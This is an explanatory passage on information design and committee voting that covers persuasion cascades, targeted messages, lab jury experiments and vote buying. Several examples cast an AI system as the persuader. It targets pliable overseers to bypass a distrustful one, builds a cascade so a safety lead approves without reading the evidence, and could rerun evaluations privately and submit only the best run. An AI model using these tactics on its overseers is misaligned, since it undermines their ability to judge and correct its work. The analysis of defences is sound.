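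Chan and colleagues study a less extreme case. Their voters think about when their votes matter, but the persuader can't use schemes in which more approvals go with weaker evidence. In a panel of three with thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and a starting belief of 0.3, shared evidence wins approval under majority rule with probability 0.5, and their solution for private messages raises this only to 0.517. Under that solution, a good project passes slightly more than half the time with the votes of the members at 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise with the votes of the members at 0.4 and 0.6. The member at 0.4 needs less convincing than shared evidence provides, and the persuader, surprisingly, uses the surplus on the strictest member, whose vote seems irrelevant under majority rule.

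That advantage disappears if the members compare messages. If the member at 0.6 learned that the other yes vote came from the member at 0.4, their belief would be only 0.42 and they would refuse. But talking before the vote may not be enough. Bardhi and Guo note that a round of discussion always allows an equilibrium in which nobody says anything informative and everyone follows their own message.

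A later version of the model in *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) assumes that voters personally lose something by voting for the proposal, some more than others. Under the persuader's best scheme of private messages, the voters who lose least are the most likely to support the proposal when it is the wrong choice. This scheme makes approval more likely than public messages would, but can't guarantee it if no voter deciding alone would have approved without persuasion.

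### Winning both sides and losing the median

In the budget example, no majority would move the budget away from 0.5, because that was already the median member's favourite. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2024) shows how private messages can defeat such a status quo.

In Titova's model, policies lie between −1 and 1, the status quo is at 0, and voters don't know where the challenger's policy is. Left voters want a policy of −0.2, right voters want 0.4, and the remaining voters want 0. To win, the challenger needs votes from both left and right voters. If all voters have the same information, the challenger can't win, because the two groups never both expect to gain from the challenger's policy.

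The challenger can't lie but can be vague. If the true policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, the challenger tells left voters only that. On average, a policy in this range is exactly as good for a left voter as the status quo, once risk is taken into account, and Titova assumes that such a voter chooses the challenger. Right voters hear that the policy is between −0.4 and 0.8, which is just enough to win their votes too. Both groups vote for the challenger whenever the policy lies in both ranges, which happens 30% of the time. Unless the policy is exactly 0, one of the two groups is then making a mistake. If the policy is 0.1, for example, left voters have helped elect someone who will move policy away from them.

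Polarisation makes this easier, because right voters who want 0.5 instead of 0.4 dislike the status quo more and will accept a vaguer message. The challenger's chance of winning then rises to about 34%. The voters in the middle never support the challenger, so a persuader who concentrated on the median would be targeting the only group it couldn't win over.

Titova assumes that people vote to express a preference and don't ask when their vote would be decisive. If they did ask, the extra information would cancel the effect of the targeting. In Bardhi and Guo's model, however, thinking about when their vote would be decisive makes members vulnerable. Publishing all the messages would protect Titova's voters however they reason.

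### Unequal votes and vetoes

Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Information design for weighted voting*, study members whose votes carry different weights. In their main example, a chief executive wants shareholders to approve the purchase of a start-up. The shareholders think the purchase has a one-third chance of being profitable, and would approve it if they thought the chance was at least one half. Approval takes four of their seven votes.

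| Votes held by each shareholder | Best approval rate with private messages |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11/12 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 8/9 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 2/3 |

With the first distribution, the executive can win with the largest shareholder and any one of the others, or with all four small shareholders. Spreading the bad purchases across these groups keeps each shareholder's error rate low enough that they still believe the messages. In the last row, the largest shareholder has bought one more vote and now has a veto. Every winning group must include that shareholder, and private messages are no better than public ones.

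Kerman and Tenev prove that when voters share a threshold and act on their own beliefs, public communication is the persuader's best choice if and only if someone has a veto. In their example, the United Nations Security Council, the five permanent members can veto substantive decisions, so a lobbyist would gain nothing by telling governments different things. Nobody can veto procedural decisions, so private messages could help there. If voters consider when their votes would decide the outcome, public communication may be the best choice even without a veto.

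When members' thresholds differ, the effect of a veto depends on who holds it. In the five-member example, a persuader who sends members separate messages can raise the approval rate under majority rule to 0.62. Giving a veto to the member with a threshold of 0.9 would cut this rate to 0.33, but giving one to the member with a threshold of 0.4 would change nothing, since that member already votes for every project that passes.

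### Separate evidence under unanimity

When a project needs several departments' consent, each may get evidence about a different part of it, such as security for the security reviewers and legal risk for the lawyers. In Bardhi and Guo's model, a project can be good for one group member and bad for another, and each member gets evidence only about their own aspect. If the aspects tend to be good or bad together, one member's approval also gives the others reason to think the project is good for them.

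In one example, three members each need to be about 96% or 97% sure that the project is good for them before they approve it. The project is good for all three with probability 0.24, bad for all three with probability 0.72, and otherwise good for some and bad for others. Under the persuader's best policy, the strictest member approves a project that is bad for them only 0.3% of the time, while the second strictest does so 52% of the time. The most lenient member gets no useful evidence and always approves.

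The most lenient member is rubber-stamping, which means approving without examining the evidence oneself. This is reasonable in the example because that member's vote matters only if the other two have approved, and the strictest member has seen a very accurate test.

The persuader gives the strictest member better evidence than it needs to win that member's vote. This loses some approvals, but it makes the other two willing to approve on much weaker evidence. When the three thresholds are slightly higher and closer together, the best policy tells the strictest member the whole truth about their aspect. Bardhi and Guo call such members "information guards". Under unanimity, the persuader still focuses most on the strictest member, but partly because of the effect on the others.

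The persuader benefits from telling a member the whole truth only if there are at least three members and the link between the aspects is moderate. If the link is weak, the others learn too little from one member's approval. If it is very strong, they will follow even a member who has seen a less accurate test. The members must also know how rigorous one another's tests are. Otherwise, the persuader would be tempted to weaken the strictest member's test slightly while the others went on trusting it.

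### Members who are harder to move

As in the earlier example of the demonstration, a proposal can pass without the median member if that member distrusts the evidence. Whether a persuader would choose that route depends on how much work each member takes. Suppose the AI system briefs the five members separately. Each briefing doubles the odds that a member gives to the project being good, except that the member at 0.6 distrusts the system, and each briefing raises that member's odds by only a fifth. Starting from a belief of 0.3, the members need the following numbers of briefings:

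| Threshold | Briefings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5 |

The system can convince a majority with as few as six briefings by targeting the members at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.75. Replacing the member at 0.75 with the median member would raise the total to ten. Under unanimity, the system must convince all five members, and the median member takes the most work.

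This example assumes that every briefing shifts people's beliefs in the system's favour. Real evidence can't always do that if people update correctly, because some of it has to be unfavourable.

### Commitment, known thresholds and correct updating

For the formula *p*/*t* to hold, the persuader must also commit to a test before knowing the result, and report the result whatever it is. An AI system that can rerun an evaluation in private and submit only the best run has not made this commitment. Members who realised this would put less weight on what it submitted.

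Titova (2021), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, studies a persuader who already knows the truth and may leave things out but can't state anything false. In the persuader's best equilibrium, it does as well as if it had committed in advance. In the persuader's worst equilibrium, the members treat vagueness as a bad sign and act as if they were fully informed. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur.

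The persuader also needs to know the members' thresholds. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a loss-averse judge and finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates this aversion. In the five-member example, suppose the system designs a test for a median threshold of 0.6, but the true threshold is 0.62. A favourable result raises belief only to 0.6, so the median member refuses and the proposal never passes. A test designed for 0.65 would have won approval 46% of the time. A persuader who is unsure of the thresholds has good reason to provide stronger evidence than the formula requires.

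Large electorates may not offer this protection. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) studies voters who have some information of their own and consider when their votes would be pivotal. In its model, public messages and independent private ones have no effect on the result of a large election. Coordinated private messages can produce any result in some equilibrium, even if the persuader doesn't know the voters' thresholds and has almost no power to commit. The persuader usually tells everyone the truth. Occasionally, it sends nearly everyone an uninformative message and a few people the opposite of the truth. Close votes happen mainly in the second case, so a voter who imagines casting the deciding vote takes their own message to mean the opposite of what it says.

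Finally, the members have to understand how the persuader chose the evidence. Suppose they believe that only 10% of bad projects pass a certain test, when in fact every project does. A pass then raises their belief from 0.3 to 0.81, which convinces everyone except the member whose threshold is 0.9. Under majority rule they therefore approve every project, whereas they would have approved at most half if they had known how the test worked.

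## Persuading a holdout through another member

In the models so far, members take in evidence without effort. A real overseer has to spend time reading it, and one who expects little from a project may reject it without looking at the evidence. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) includes this effort in a model where a persuader, called the sponsor, needs a committee's approval. Under unanimity the holdout must still consent, but the sponsor often does best by giving the evidence to another member, whose approval can then persuade the holdout.

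### When a member reads the evidence

A member gains *G* from a project that suits them, loses *L* from one that doesn't, and gets nothing if the committee refuses. The member initially thinks the project suits them with probability *p*. Only the sponsor can supply the file of evidence. Reading it takes time and effort equivalent to a loss of *c*, and reveals for certain whether the member would gain or lose from the project.

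A member who approves without reading expects *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. A member who reads, and then approves only a project that suits them, expects *pG* − *c*. Comparing these payoffs gives three cut-offs:

- Reading is better than refusing outright if *p* ≥ *c*/*G*.
- Approving unread is better than refusing if *p* ≥ *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is the approval threshold derived earlier.
- Approving unread is better than reading if *p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*L*, because the expected loss that reading would prevent, (1 − *p*)*L*, is then no more than *c*.

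The cut-offs come in this order as long as *c* is less than *GL*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and they separate four types of member:

| Chance that the project suits the member | Type | Without the file | With the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Hard-core opponent | Refuses | Refuses unread |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Mellow opponent | Refuses | Reads it, then decides |
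| 0.5 to 0.8 | Moderate ally | Approves | Reads it, then decides |
| Above 0.8 | Champion | Approves | Approves unread |

A sponsor facing a single decision-maker needs to hand over the file only if that person is a mellow opponent. A moderate ally would like to read it but will sign without it, so the sponsor withholds it.

### Two signatures and one reader

Suppose the AI research system needs signatures from an engineer and a safety lead. Any project that benefits the safety lead also benefits the engineer, but some benefit only the engineer. Caillaud and Tirole call such benefits nested. The engineer gains with probability 0.6 and the safety lead with probability 0.4, so the safety lead is the holdout.

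If the system gives the file to the safety lead, the project passes 40% of the time. If it gives the file to the engineer instead, the engineer approves 60% of the time. When the safety lead knows that the engineer has read the file and approved, she puts the chance of gaining at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. That is above 0.5, so she signs without reading, and the project passes 60% of the time. This is a persuasion cascade, in which one member's informed approval persuades another to approve.

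The safety lead is acting sensibly. In 40% of all cases a project passes and benefits them, and in 20% a project passes and harms them, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Reading the file in the engineer's place would also have given them 0.2, after subtracting the effort of reading. They would do better if they could read it after the engineer had approved, but neither the system nor the engineer has a reason to let them. By then the engineer knows the project is good from their own point of view and wants it to pass.

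The safety lead's doubts still limit whose approval the system can use to persuade them. If the safety lead's chance of gaining is 0.4, an endorser's chance can be at most 0.8, since 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 is just enough to convince the safety lead.

### Why an enthusiast is a poor endorser

If the engineer's chance of gaining rises to 0.85, the engineer becomes a champion, who will sign without reading the file. The safety lead then learns nothing from the signature, so the system has to give the file to the safety lead after all, and the probability of approval falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

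Even a careful approval from this engineer would not have convinced the safety lead, whose belief would have risen only to 0.4/0.85, or 0.47. Either problem can occur without the other. If the safety lead started at 0.45, a careful approval would be convincing, but the engineer still wouldn't read the file. An engineer at 0.75 would read it, but couldn't convince a safety lead who started at 0.35.

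| Engineer's chance | Safety lead's chance | Who reads the file | Probability of approval | If the safety lead decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Engineer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | Safety lead | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.85 | 0.4 | Safety lead | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | Engineer | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Making the project safer for an ally can backfire in the same way. If the engineer is at 0.6 and the system cuts the engineer's possible loss from 1 to 0.4, the cut-off for approving without reading drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The engineer stops reading, and approval again falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

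### When another veto helps the persuader

In the fourth row of the table, the safety lead is a hard-core opponent who would refuse even if given the file. The engineer is also sceptical, but with a belief of 0.25 finds the file just worth reading. If the engineer approves, the safety lead's belief rises to 0.15/0.25, or 0.6, and the safety lead signs. Adding the engineer, who also has a veto, raises the chance of approval from zero to 25%.

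The effect of an extra veto depends on who joins whom. Here it helps the system because the new member is friendlier than the safety lead and willing to read. If the engineer had been the sole approver, adding the safety lead would have left the chance at 25%. In the earlier pair, with the engineer at 0.6 and the safety lead at 0.4, adding the safety lead would have cut the chance from 100% to 60%.

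Caillaud and Tirole's result concerns committees drawn at random. Suppose half the people in a pool are like this engineer and half like this safety lead, and that either type will follow an engineer who has read the file and approved. A single approver drawn from the pool passes the project 12.5% of the time. A pair passes it 18.75% of the time, because three pairs in four include someone who will read the file.

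In Bardhi and Guo's model, by contrast, adding a member never helps the persuader, because investigating is free and the persuader can choose how precise the evidence is. Such a persuader could win over the safety lead at 0.15 directly, with a test that produced a favourable result 30% of the time (0.15/0.5), which is better than the 25% available through the engineer.

The engineer's approval is useful to the system partly because it is less precise than the file. Even if reading the file took no effort and still revealed everything, adding the engineer would raise the safety lead's approval rate from 15% to 25%.

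### Endorsers under majority rule

Caillaud and Tirole extend the nested case to larger committees, distinguishing the voting pivot from the informational pivot. When the rule requires *k* votes, the voting pivot is the *k*-th most favourable member. The informational pivot is the most favourable member who will still read the file and whose approval would convince the voting pivot.

Suppose five members have chances of gaining of 0.85, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. Under single sign-off, the member at 0.85 signs without reading the file. Under majority rule, the system needs the median member, at 0.4. It shows the file to the member at 0.7, whose approval raises the median member's belief to 0.57. The project then passes 70% of the time, compared with 40% if the median member had read the file. Under unanimity, approval from the member at 0.7 would raise the holdout's belief from 0.25 to only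 0.36, so the system shows the file to the median member instead.

Under majority rule, this result also requires either that members can see who has read the file and discuss it openly before voting, or that enough members to block the project can agree to reject a scheme that would leave them worse off. When benefits aren't nested, the sponsor may need several readers, each reading only after the earlier ones have approved. The first may then decide that the chance of all of them approving is too small to justify the effort of reading.

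Political scientists have found similar go-betweens in models where reading takes no effort. *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) models an interest group that knows the quality of a reform, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The group can show its evidence to everyone or to one policymaker, who then publicly endorses the reform or doesn't. If the median policymaker wants a quality of at least 0.7, public evidence gets the reform through 30% of the time. A colleague who wants only 0.4 will endorse it 60% of the time, and the reforms that colleague endorses have an average quality of exactly 0.7, so the median policymaker follows the endorsement.

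A colleague whose standard is only 0.3 is no use to the group, because the average quality of what they endorse is 0.65. This colleague would look at the evidence, as the engineer at 0.75 would, but approves too much for an endorsement to be convincing. If there is a 20% chance that the group's information is worthless, endorsers need a standard of at least 0.5, which leaves fewer suitable people.

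The calculation also assumes that the person who decides whether to hold a vote is willing to hold one. Suppose the median wants a quality of at least 0.6, but the chair wants at least 0.85. The chair expects the group to win over the median once a vote is open. The reforms the median would then approve have an average quality of 0.8, which is too low for the chair. Any colleague strict enough to reassure the chair would be stricter than the median, so the group would be tempted to bypass them. The group therefore has to convince the chair directly, and the reform passes 15% of the time.

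Schnakenberg (2017) finds in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* that when access to legislators is costly, interest groups prefer to inform allies, who then persuade less sympathetic colleagues. Awad (2020) finds in *Persuasive Lobbying with Allied Legislators* that competing groups have to work through more moderate go-betweens than a single group would.

### Uncertainty about who has read the file

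A sponsor can do better than the plain cascade by leaving members unsure whether anyone has read the evidence. Suppose the project has a 0.6 chance of suiting the engineer and a 0.4 chance of suiting the safety lead. In the plain cascade, the engineer's approval makes the safety lead more confident than they need to be to sign. The system could instead commit to giving the engineer the file only half the time, and to telling the safety lead the result only when it is unfavourable. The project would then pass 80% of the time and suit the safety lead in half of those cases, which is just enough to get their signature.

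Two members who both start at 0.4 and have identical interests would pass a project 40% of the time through a plain cascade. Under the best scheme of this kind, each reads the file a quarter of the time and half the time nobody does, which raises approval to 70%. Caillaud and Tirole show that this ambiguity can sometimes win over even two hard-core opponents, since each may be willing to read the file if they think the other has probably already read it and approved. They compare it to interesting two speakers in a conference by telling each that the other will probably come.

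These schemes are more fragile than the plain cascade. The two members at 0.4 would both want to refuse a project that neither had read, so a short conversation before the vote would protect them. A conversation might not help the safety lead in the first example, because the engineer favours approval even without reading the project and has no reason to admit not having read it.

The sponsor also has to keep its commitment. Once the safety lead is willing to treat silence as a reason to sign, the system gains by never giving the engineer the file. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) studies a proposer that runs a test in public view but sees the result privately and can misreport it. Such a proposer would always send each member whichever message was most likely to win their vote, so members learn nothing from private messages except that there is a proposal. The proposer can achieve anything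 with public messages that it can with private ones. The gains from private persuasion in the previous section therefore depend on commitment too.

The plain cascade can still work when members talk to each other, and even when they pass the file around, because an endorser who has found that the project suits them has the same interest as the sponsor. Caillaud and Tirole call this result fragile. For instance, if the engineer still had some doubt after reading the file, they might pass it on for a second opinion.

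More conversation doesn't always weaken a persuader. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, give an example with nine people, five of whom must be persuaded. Each initially gives the persuader's claim a probability of one third and must reach one half to be persuaded. With private messages, the persuader succeeds with probability 14/15. If four pairs share their messages, the probability falls to 8/9. If all nine sit in a circle and each sees both neighbours' messages, it returns to 14/15, because the persuader knows who talks to whom and can design the messages accordingly. It falls to 2/3 only when everyone sees every message.

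### Separate interests and separate reading

A cascade works only if one member's gain makes another's more likely, a condition Caillaud and Tirole call internal congruence. If the engineer's and the safety lead's gains were independent, the engineer's approval would leave the safety lead's belief at 0.4, and the system would have to approach the holdout directly. If the gains are nested with probability *ρ* and independent otherwise, the engineer's approval convinces the safety lead only if *ρ* is at least 0.375. If what suits one member tends to harm the other, the engineer's approval makes the safety lead more doubtful.

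Unrelated interests can also keep a project from passing. If two members with unrelated interests each have a 0.4 chance that the project suits them, both would have to read the file, and the project would suit both only 16% of the time. The first reader would give up 0.2 for a 0.16 chance of gaining 1, so neither member reads the file and the project doesn't pass.

Letting the holdout read the file prevents the cascade even when interests are nested. If the project has a 0.6 chance of suiting the engineer and a 0.4 chance of suiting the safety lead, the safety lead would read the file, and the engineer could leave the reading to them. The project would then pass only when it suited both, which is 40% of the time. Requiring both to read the file would probably still produce only one reader, because nobody in the model can check whether a member has read it.

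With the two at 0.25 and 0.15, the same access would end all approvals. The engineer would expect the safety lead to read the file too, leaving only a 15% chance of getting a project through, so the engineer would not think reading it worth the effort. That would prevent the 10% of cases in which a project passes and harms the safety lead, but it would also block the 15% that would have suited them both.

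## Laboratory experiments on unanimity and majority

Several results in the information models depend on whether people consider when their vote would change the outcome. Economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether people do this, usually giving each member of a small group one piece of evidence about a question and paying the group for a correct answer.

### Voting against one's own evidence

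Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that requiring a jury to be unanimous can make wrongful convictions more likely. The same argument applies to a panel of reviewers. Suppose five reviewers must all approve a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each privately runs one test, which is favourable 70% of the time if the project is good and 30% of the time if it is bad. They consider approving a bad project as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one, so each has an approval threshold of 0.5, meaning they want the project approved only if it is more likely to be good than bad.

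A reviewer with an unfavourable result gives the project only a 30% chance of being good. But under unanimity, that reviewer's vote changes the outcome only if the other four all vote yes. If those four followed their tests, there are four favourable results and one unfavourable one, and the project has about a 93% chance of being good. The reviewer should therefore vote yes, even with a threshold of 0.9.

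If everyone ignored their tests like this, a yes vote would give no information about the project. In equilibrium, reviewers with favourable results always vote yes, and those with unfavourable results vote yes 58% of the time, which leaves them indifferent between the two votes. Majority rule avoids this problem because a vote matters only if the other four reviewers split two against two. Their results then cancel out, so each reviewer can follow their own test.

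| Rule and behaviour | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, reviewers follow their tests | 84% | 16% |
| Unanimity, reviewers follow their tests | 17% | 0.2% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting as predicted | 51% | 18% |
| Unanimity, half as many yes votes after unfavourable tests | 30% | 3% |

When reviewers vote strategically, unanimity approves slightly more bad projects than majority rule does and refuses about half of the good ones. Unanimity does worse with a larger panel. With twelve reviewers, it approves about 21% of bad projects, while a rule requiring seven votes approves about 4%. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says that unanimity gives jurors "perverse incentives". These incentives would also help a persuader, since a holdout who votes strategically gives their own doubts less weight.

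### Strategic voting without discussion

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the argument on groups of three and six under majority and unanimity rules. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

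Both findings can be true because small departures from the predicted behaviour have large effects under unanimity. If reviewers with unfavourable results in the five-reviewer example vote yes half as often as predicted, the share of bad projects that pass falls from 18% to 3%. The share of good projects that pass also falls, from 51% to 30%, so the panel becomes safer mainly by rejecting more projects of both kinds. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both the individual votes and the group verdicts with a model in which people make random errors.

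The later *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a stricter standard of doubt, and again found strategic voting, though generally less than predicted. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) did not tell participants how reliable the evidence was, but participants still voted strategically. This setup is closer to real oversight, where nobody knows exactly how often a colleague's judgement is right.

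A different kind of veto may avoid much of the problem. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, compared unanimity with majority rule plus a veto, which lets each member vote for either option or block the proposal. A member with mild doubts can then vote no without overriding everyone else. This rule performed better than unanimity in the experiment, although its success depended on how the researchers described it to participants. An organisation can therefore let every overseer stop a project without requiring all of them to approve it.

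### Talking before the vote

In most of the experiments above, people voted without talking. When Guarnaschelli and colleagues let groups hold a straw poll first, most of the difference between the rules disappeared. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv found the same in 2011 with groups that could chat freely. Members shared what they knew, reached a consensus and voted together, so it hardly mattered how many votes the rule required. They were mostly truthful even when their interests conflicted, although theory predicts that such members will distort what they report.

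This makes it harder to infer a persuader's target from the voting rule. If a group under majority rule talks until everyone agrees, no single vote decides the outcome, and the person who matters most may be whoever changed the discussion. A list of the members' initial thresholds would not identify that person.

Discussion takes time, however, and Puca, Saral and Sepe (2022), in *The Value of Consensus*, studied what happens when groups have to pay for it. Groups of five had to decide whether a box contained mostly red or mostly blue balls. Each member drew one ball, which showed the box's main colour 70% of the time. Talking was free for some groups, and cost others 20 or 60 points per person per minute, out of a possible 100 points for a correct answer. The experiment compared three rules:

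| Rule | Votes needed to choose a colour | Members needed to open a chat | Members needed to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 for either | 3 | 3 |
| Consensus unanimity | 5 for either, otherwise no decision | 1 | 5 |
| Veto unanimity | 5 for red, otherwise blue | 5 | 1 |

When talking was free, majority and consensus unanimity led to similarly good decisions, and veto unanimity did slightly worse. When talking cost money, groups under majority and veto unanimity talked significantly less often. Only one group in 640 under consensus unanimity chose not to talk, and consensus groups made the best decisions, followed by majority groups and then veto groups.

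Consensus groups had a strong reason to talk, because five people voting on their own draws would all agree only about 17% of the time. But they also needed just one willing member to open a chat, while veto groups needed all five. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the voting rule from the effect of the rule about talking. Veto unanimity is the closer comparison for a panel that approves proposals by unanimity. The poor result under veto unanimity suggests that such a panel might benefit from letting any one member call a discussion, even if approval still takes every vote.

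In half the rounds, one member of each group was an expert who drew three balls instead of one. Groups with an expert talked more, but their decisions improved only under majority and consensus unanimity.

### Leaving the awkward vote to colleagues

Members may also care about how they personally voted. For example, a scientist who advises a drug regulator may fear blame for voting to approve a drug that turns out to have severe side effects. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) argue in *A rationale for unanimity in committees* that unanimity works better than majority rule in such cases. They tested this on 186 people in groups of three.

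Each member saw a red or blue signal that was right 60% of the time, sent the others a message naming a colour, and then voted. In one version, a correct group decision earned everyone 40 points, and anyone who voted red got 10 more whether or not red was correct. In the other version, the amounts were 35 and 15. The bonus made red the comfortable choice, like voting against a risky drug. Blue was worth choosing only if all three members had blue signals.

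Under majority rule, a member can do best by voting red while getting the other two to vote blue. That gives a member with a red signal a reason to report a blue one. Under the unanimity rule in the experiment, the group could choose blue only if all three members gave up the bonus. If they failed to agree in three attempts, the decision was red and everyone got the bonus, so no member could keep it while the others gave it up.

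| Outcome | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports of red signals, small bonus | 90% | 96% |
| Truthful reports of red signals, large bonus | 79% | 94% |
| Blue chosen when all three signals were blue, small bonus | 61% | 83% |
| Blue chosen when all three signals were blue, large bonus | 60% | 83% |

Members were about equally truthful about blue signals under both rules. The estimated effect of a colleague's message on a member's vote was more than a third smaller under majority rule than under unanimity. Breitmoser and Valasek classify 20% to 26% of members under majority rule as free-riders, who tended to report blue and vote red, and estimate that there were none under unanimity.

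This advantage of unanimity depends on members wanting the same outcome, so it would not remove the conflict between the engineer and the safety lead over projects that suit only the engineer.

Even under majority rule, people were much more cooperative than the theory predicts. With the large bonus, groups chose blue 60% of the time when all three signals were blue, although in the most efficient equilibrium everyone sends meaningless messages and votes red. Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, find that members judged the truthfulness of others' messages fairly well but greatly overestimated the chance that their own vote would be decisive. Members also read too much into the evidence, and allowing for this raised the share of behaviour the model could explain from about 40% to 87%.

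Bardhi and Guo's scheme would work poorly on people like this, because it relies on members approving based on what would be true in a very rare close vote. They might be more vulnerable to separate messages that make each of them too confident, since they seem to vote on what they believe and to treat their own vote as important. The strategic voting that Guarnaschelli and colleagues found perhaps takes less reasoning, because under unanimity it is easy to see that a single no overrides everyone else.

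### What holding out costs

Whether a holdout keeps refusing depends partly on what happens if the group fails to agree. Under consensus unanimity, Puca and colleagues gave each member 100 points for a correct decision, nothing for a wrong one and 1 point for no decision. A member who disagreed with the other four therefore did better by giving in if there was more than a 1% chance that the others were right. Under veto unanimity, a member who refused red left the group with blue, which earned 100 points if it was correct, so that member had reason to hold out whenever blue seemed more likely to be correct.

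The content of the chats fits this difference. When talking cost money, 61% of the chat under consensus unanimity was about coordinating on a decision, compared with 22% under majority and 15% under veto unanimity. Some of this was probably people checking that they agreed, so it doesn't directly measure pressure on dissenters. A consensus holdout could also keep everyone paying for the chat, since it ended only when all five agreed to end it. But chats averaged only 16 seconds across the experiment, which would have cost each member about 5 points at the lower price and 16 at the higher.

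A persuader who wants a holdout to give in therefore benefits from a rule that makes disagreement bad for everyone. The unanimity rule in Breitmoser and Valasek's experiment, however, put pressure only on members who wanted blue. They had to win over the others within three attempts, while members who wanted red could wait for the attempts to run out.

These experiments leave out most of the social pressure on a holdout. Breitmoser and Valasek formed new groups after every round, and Puca and colleagues asked people not to identify themselves in the chat. Someone who blocks a project at work may have to face its supporters afterwards and may depend on them for help or promotion, which probably makes giving in more tempting than it was in the laboratory. But participants earned only around €20 on average in both experiments, and approving a bad project at work may do enough harm to make a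 holdout more stubborn.

### When an outsider pays for votes

None of the experiments so far included an outsider who wanted a particular result, so they show how members use evidence but not whom a persuader would approach. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) comes closer to answering that question, although its persuaders offered money instead of evidence.

In their main games, 162 students played lobbies competing for the votes of seven computerised legislators under majority rule. One lobby wanted to change policy and the other wanted to keep the status quo. Each legislator voted for whichever option gave it the higher payoff, counting its own preference and any payment. In half of the sessions, the lobby that wanted change made its offers first, and its rival could see them before responding. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows that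 a lobby that moves first may find it cheaper to buy more votes than it needs, because a bare majority is easy to break.

| Legislators' initial preferences | Most the rival should pay | Predicted number of offers | Average number of offers | First lobby won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven nearly neutral | 12 | 7 | 5.6 | 80% |
| All seven opposed to change | 12 | 4 | 4.9 | 73% |
| Three in favour, four opposed | 12 | 1 | 2.5 | 76% |
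| Three in favour, four opposed | 60 | 6 | 5.1 | 49% |

The third row is the best test of the claim about the median member. The three supporters value change at 12.5 points each, so a rival willing to spend only 12 can't win them over. The first lobby needs one more vote. The four opponents are identical, so any of them can serve as the median, and an offer of 32 would secure one. The first lobby most often made a single offer, as predicted, but the average was 2.5 offers, and it offered 70 points in total instead of 32.

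In the last row, the rival can afford to win over supporters of the first lobby too. The first lobby should then pay all three of its supporters 7 or 8 points each and three opponents about 40 each. The students made many more offers than in the third row, but they often distributed the money badly. In theory, the first lobby wins every time in all four rows, but here it won only about half the time. Some rivals also spent more than winning was worth to them.

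The students therefore responded to the median member's position, but many bought more votes than they needed under the theory. It is unclear how far this applies to persuasion by argument, because a lobby has to pay each legislator separately, while a persuader can show everyone the same evidence with little extra effort.

The pattern was weaker when the two lobbies made their offers at the same time. With three legislators in favour and four opposed, the first lobby made an average of 4.6 offers against the weak rival and 4.8 against the strong one. A lobby that couldn't see what its rival would do spread its money widely, even when paying one well-chosen legislator might have been enough.

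## Records of lobbying and vote buying in legislatures and councils

In models of vote buying, a buyer such as a lobbyist, party leader or foreign government offers members money or favours instead of evidence, and each member weighs the offer against how much they dislike the proposal. The buyer still has to decide whom to approach. Payments leave better records than arguments do, so researchers can compare the models' predictions with what donors and governments did.

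### Buying votes with and without a rival

Suppose one of five members already favours a project, and the other four would need 1, 2, 6 and 9 points to accept it. Under single sign-off, the buyer pays nothing because the member in favour can approve the project. Under majority rule, the buyer pays 1 and 2 points, with the larger payment going to the median member. Under unanimity, the buyer pays 18 points, half of them to the most opposed member. *On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder, 1991) reaches the same conclusion about majority rule in a spatial model, where the largest payments go to members who are slightly opposed to the change, not to strong supporters or strong opponents.

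If a rival bids last, the buyer may need one of the larger coalitions that Groseclose and Snyder describe. For example, seven members might not care about the outcome, and a rival might be willing to spend 12 points to stop the project. If the buyer holds four votes, the rival needs to win back only one, so the buyer must pay each member 12, or 48 in all. With five votes, the rival must win back two, so the buyer can pay 6 each, or 30 in all. Six votes cost 24 and all seven cost 21. But if members dislike the project so much that each needs more than 18 points just to make up for voting yes, four votes are the cheapest option.

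Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out when the buyer should pay a bare majority and when it should pay everyone, and found that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder replied in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) that the condition holds if the winning buyer leaves at least one member of the coalition unpaid.

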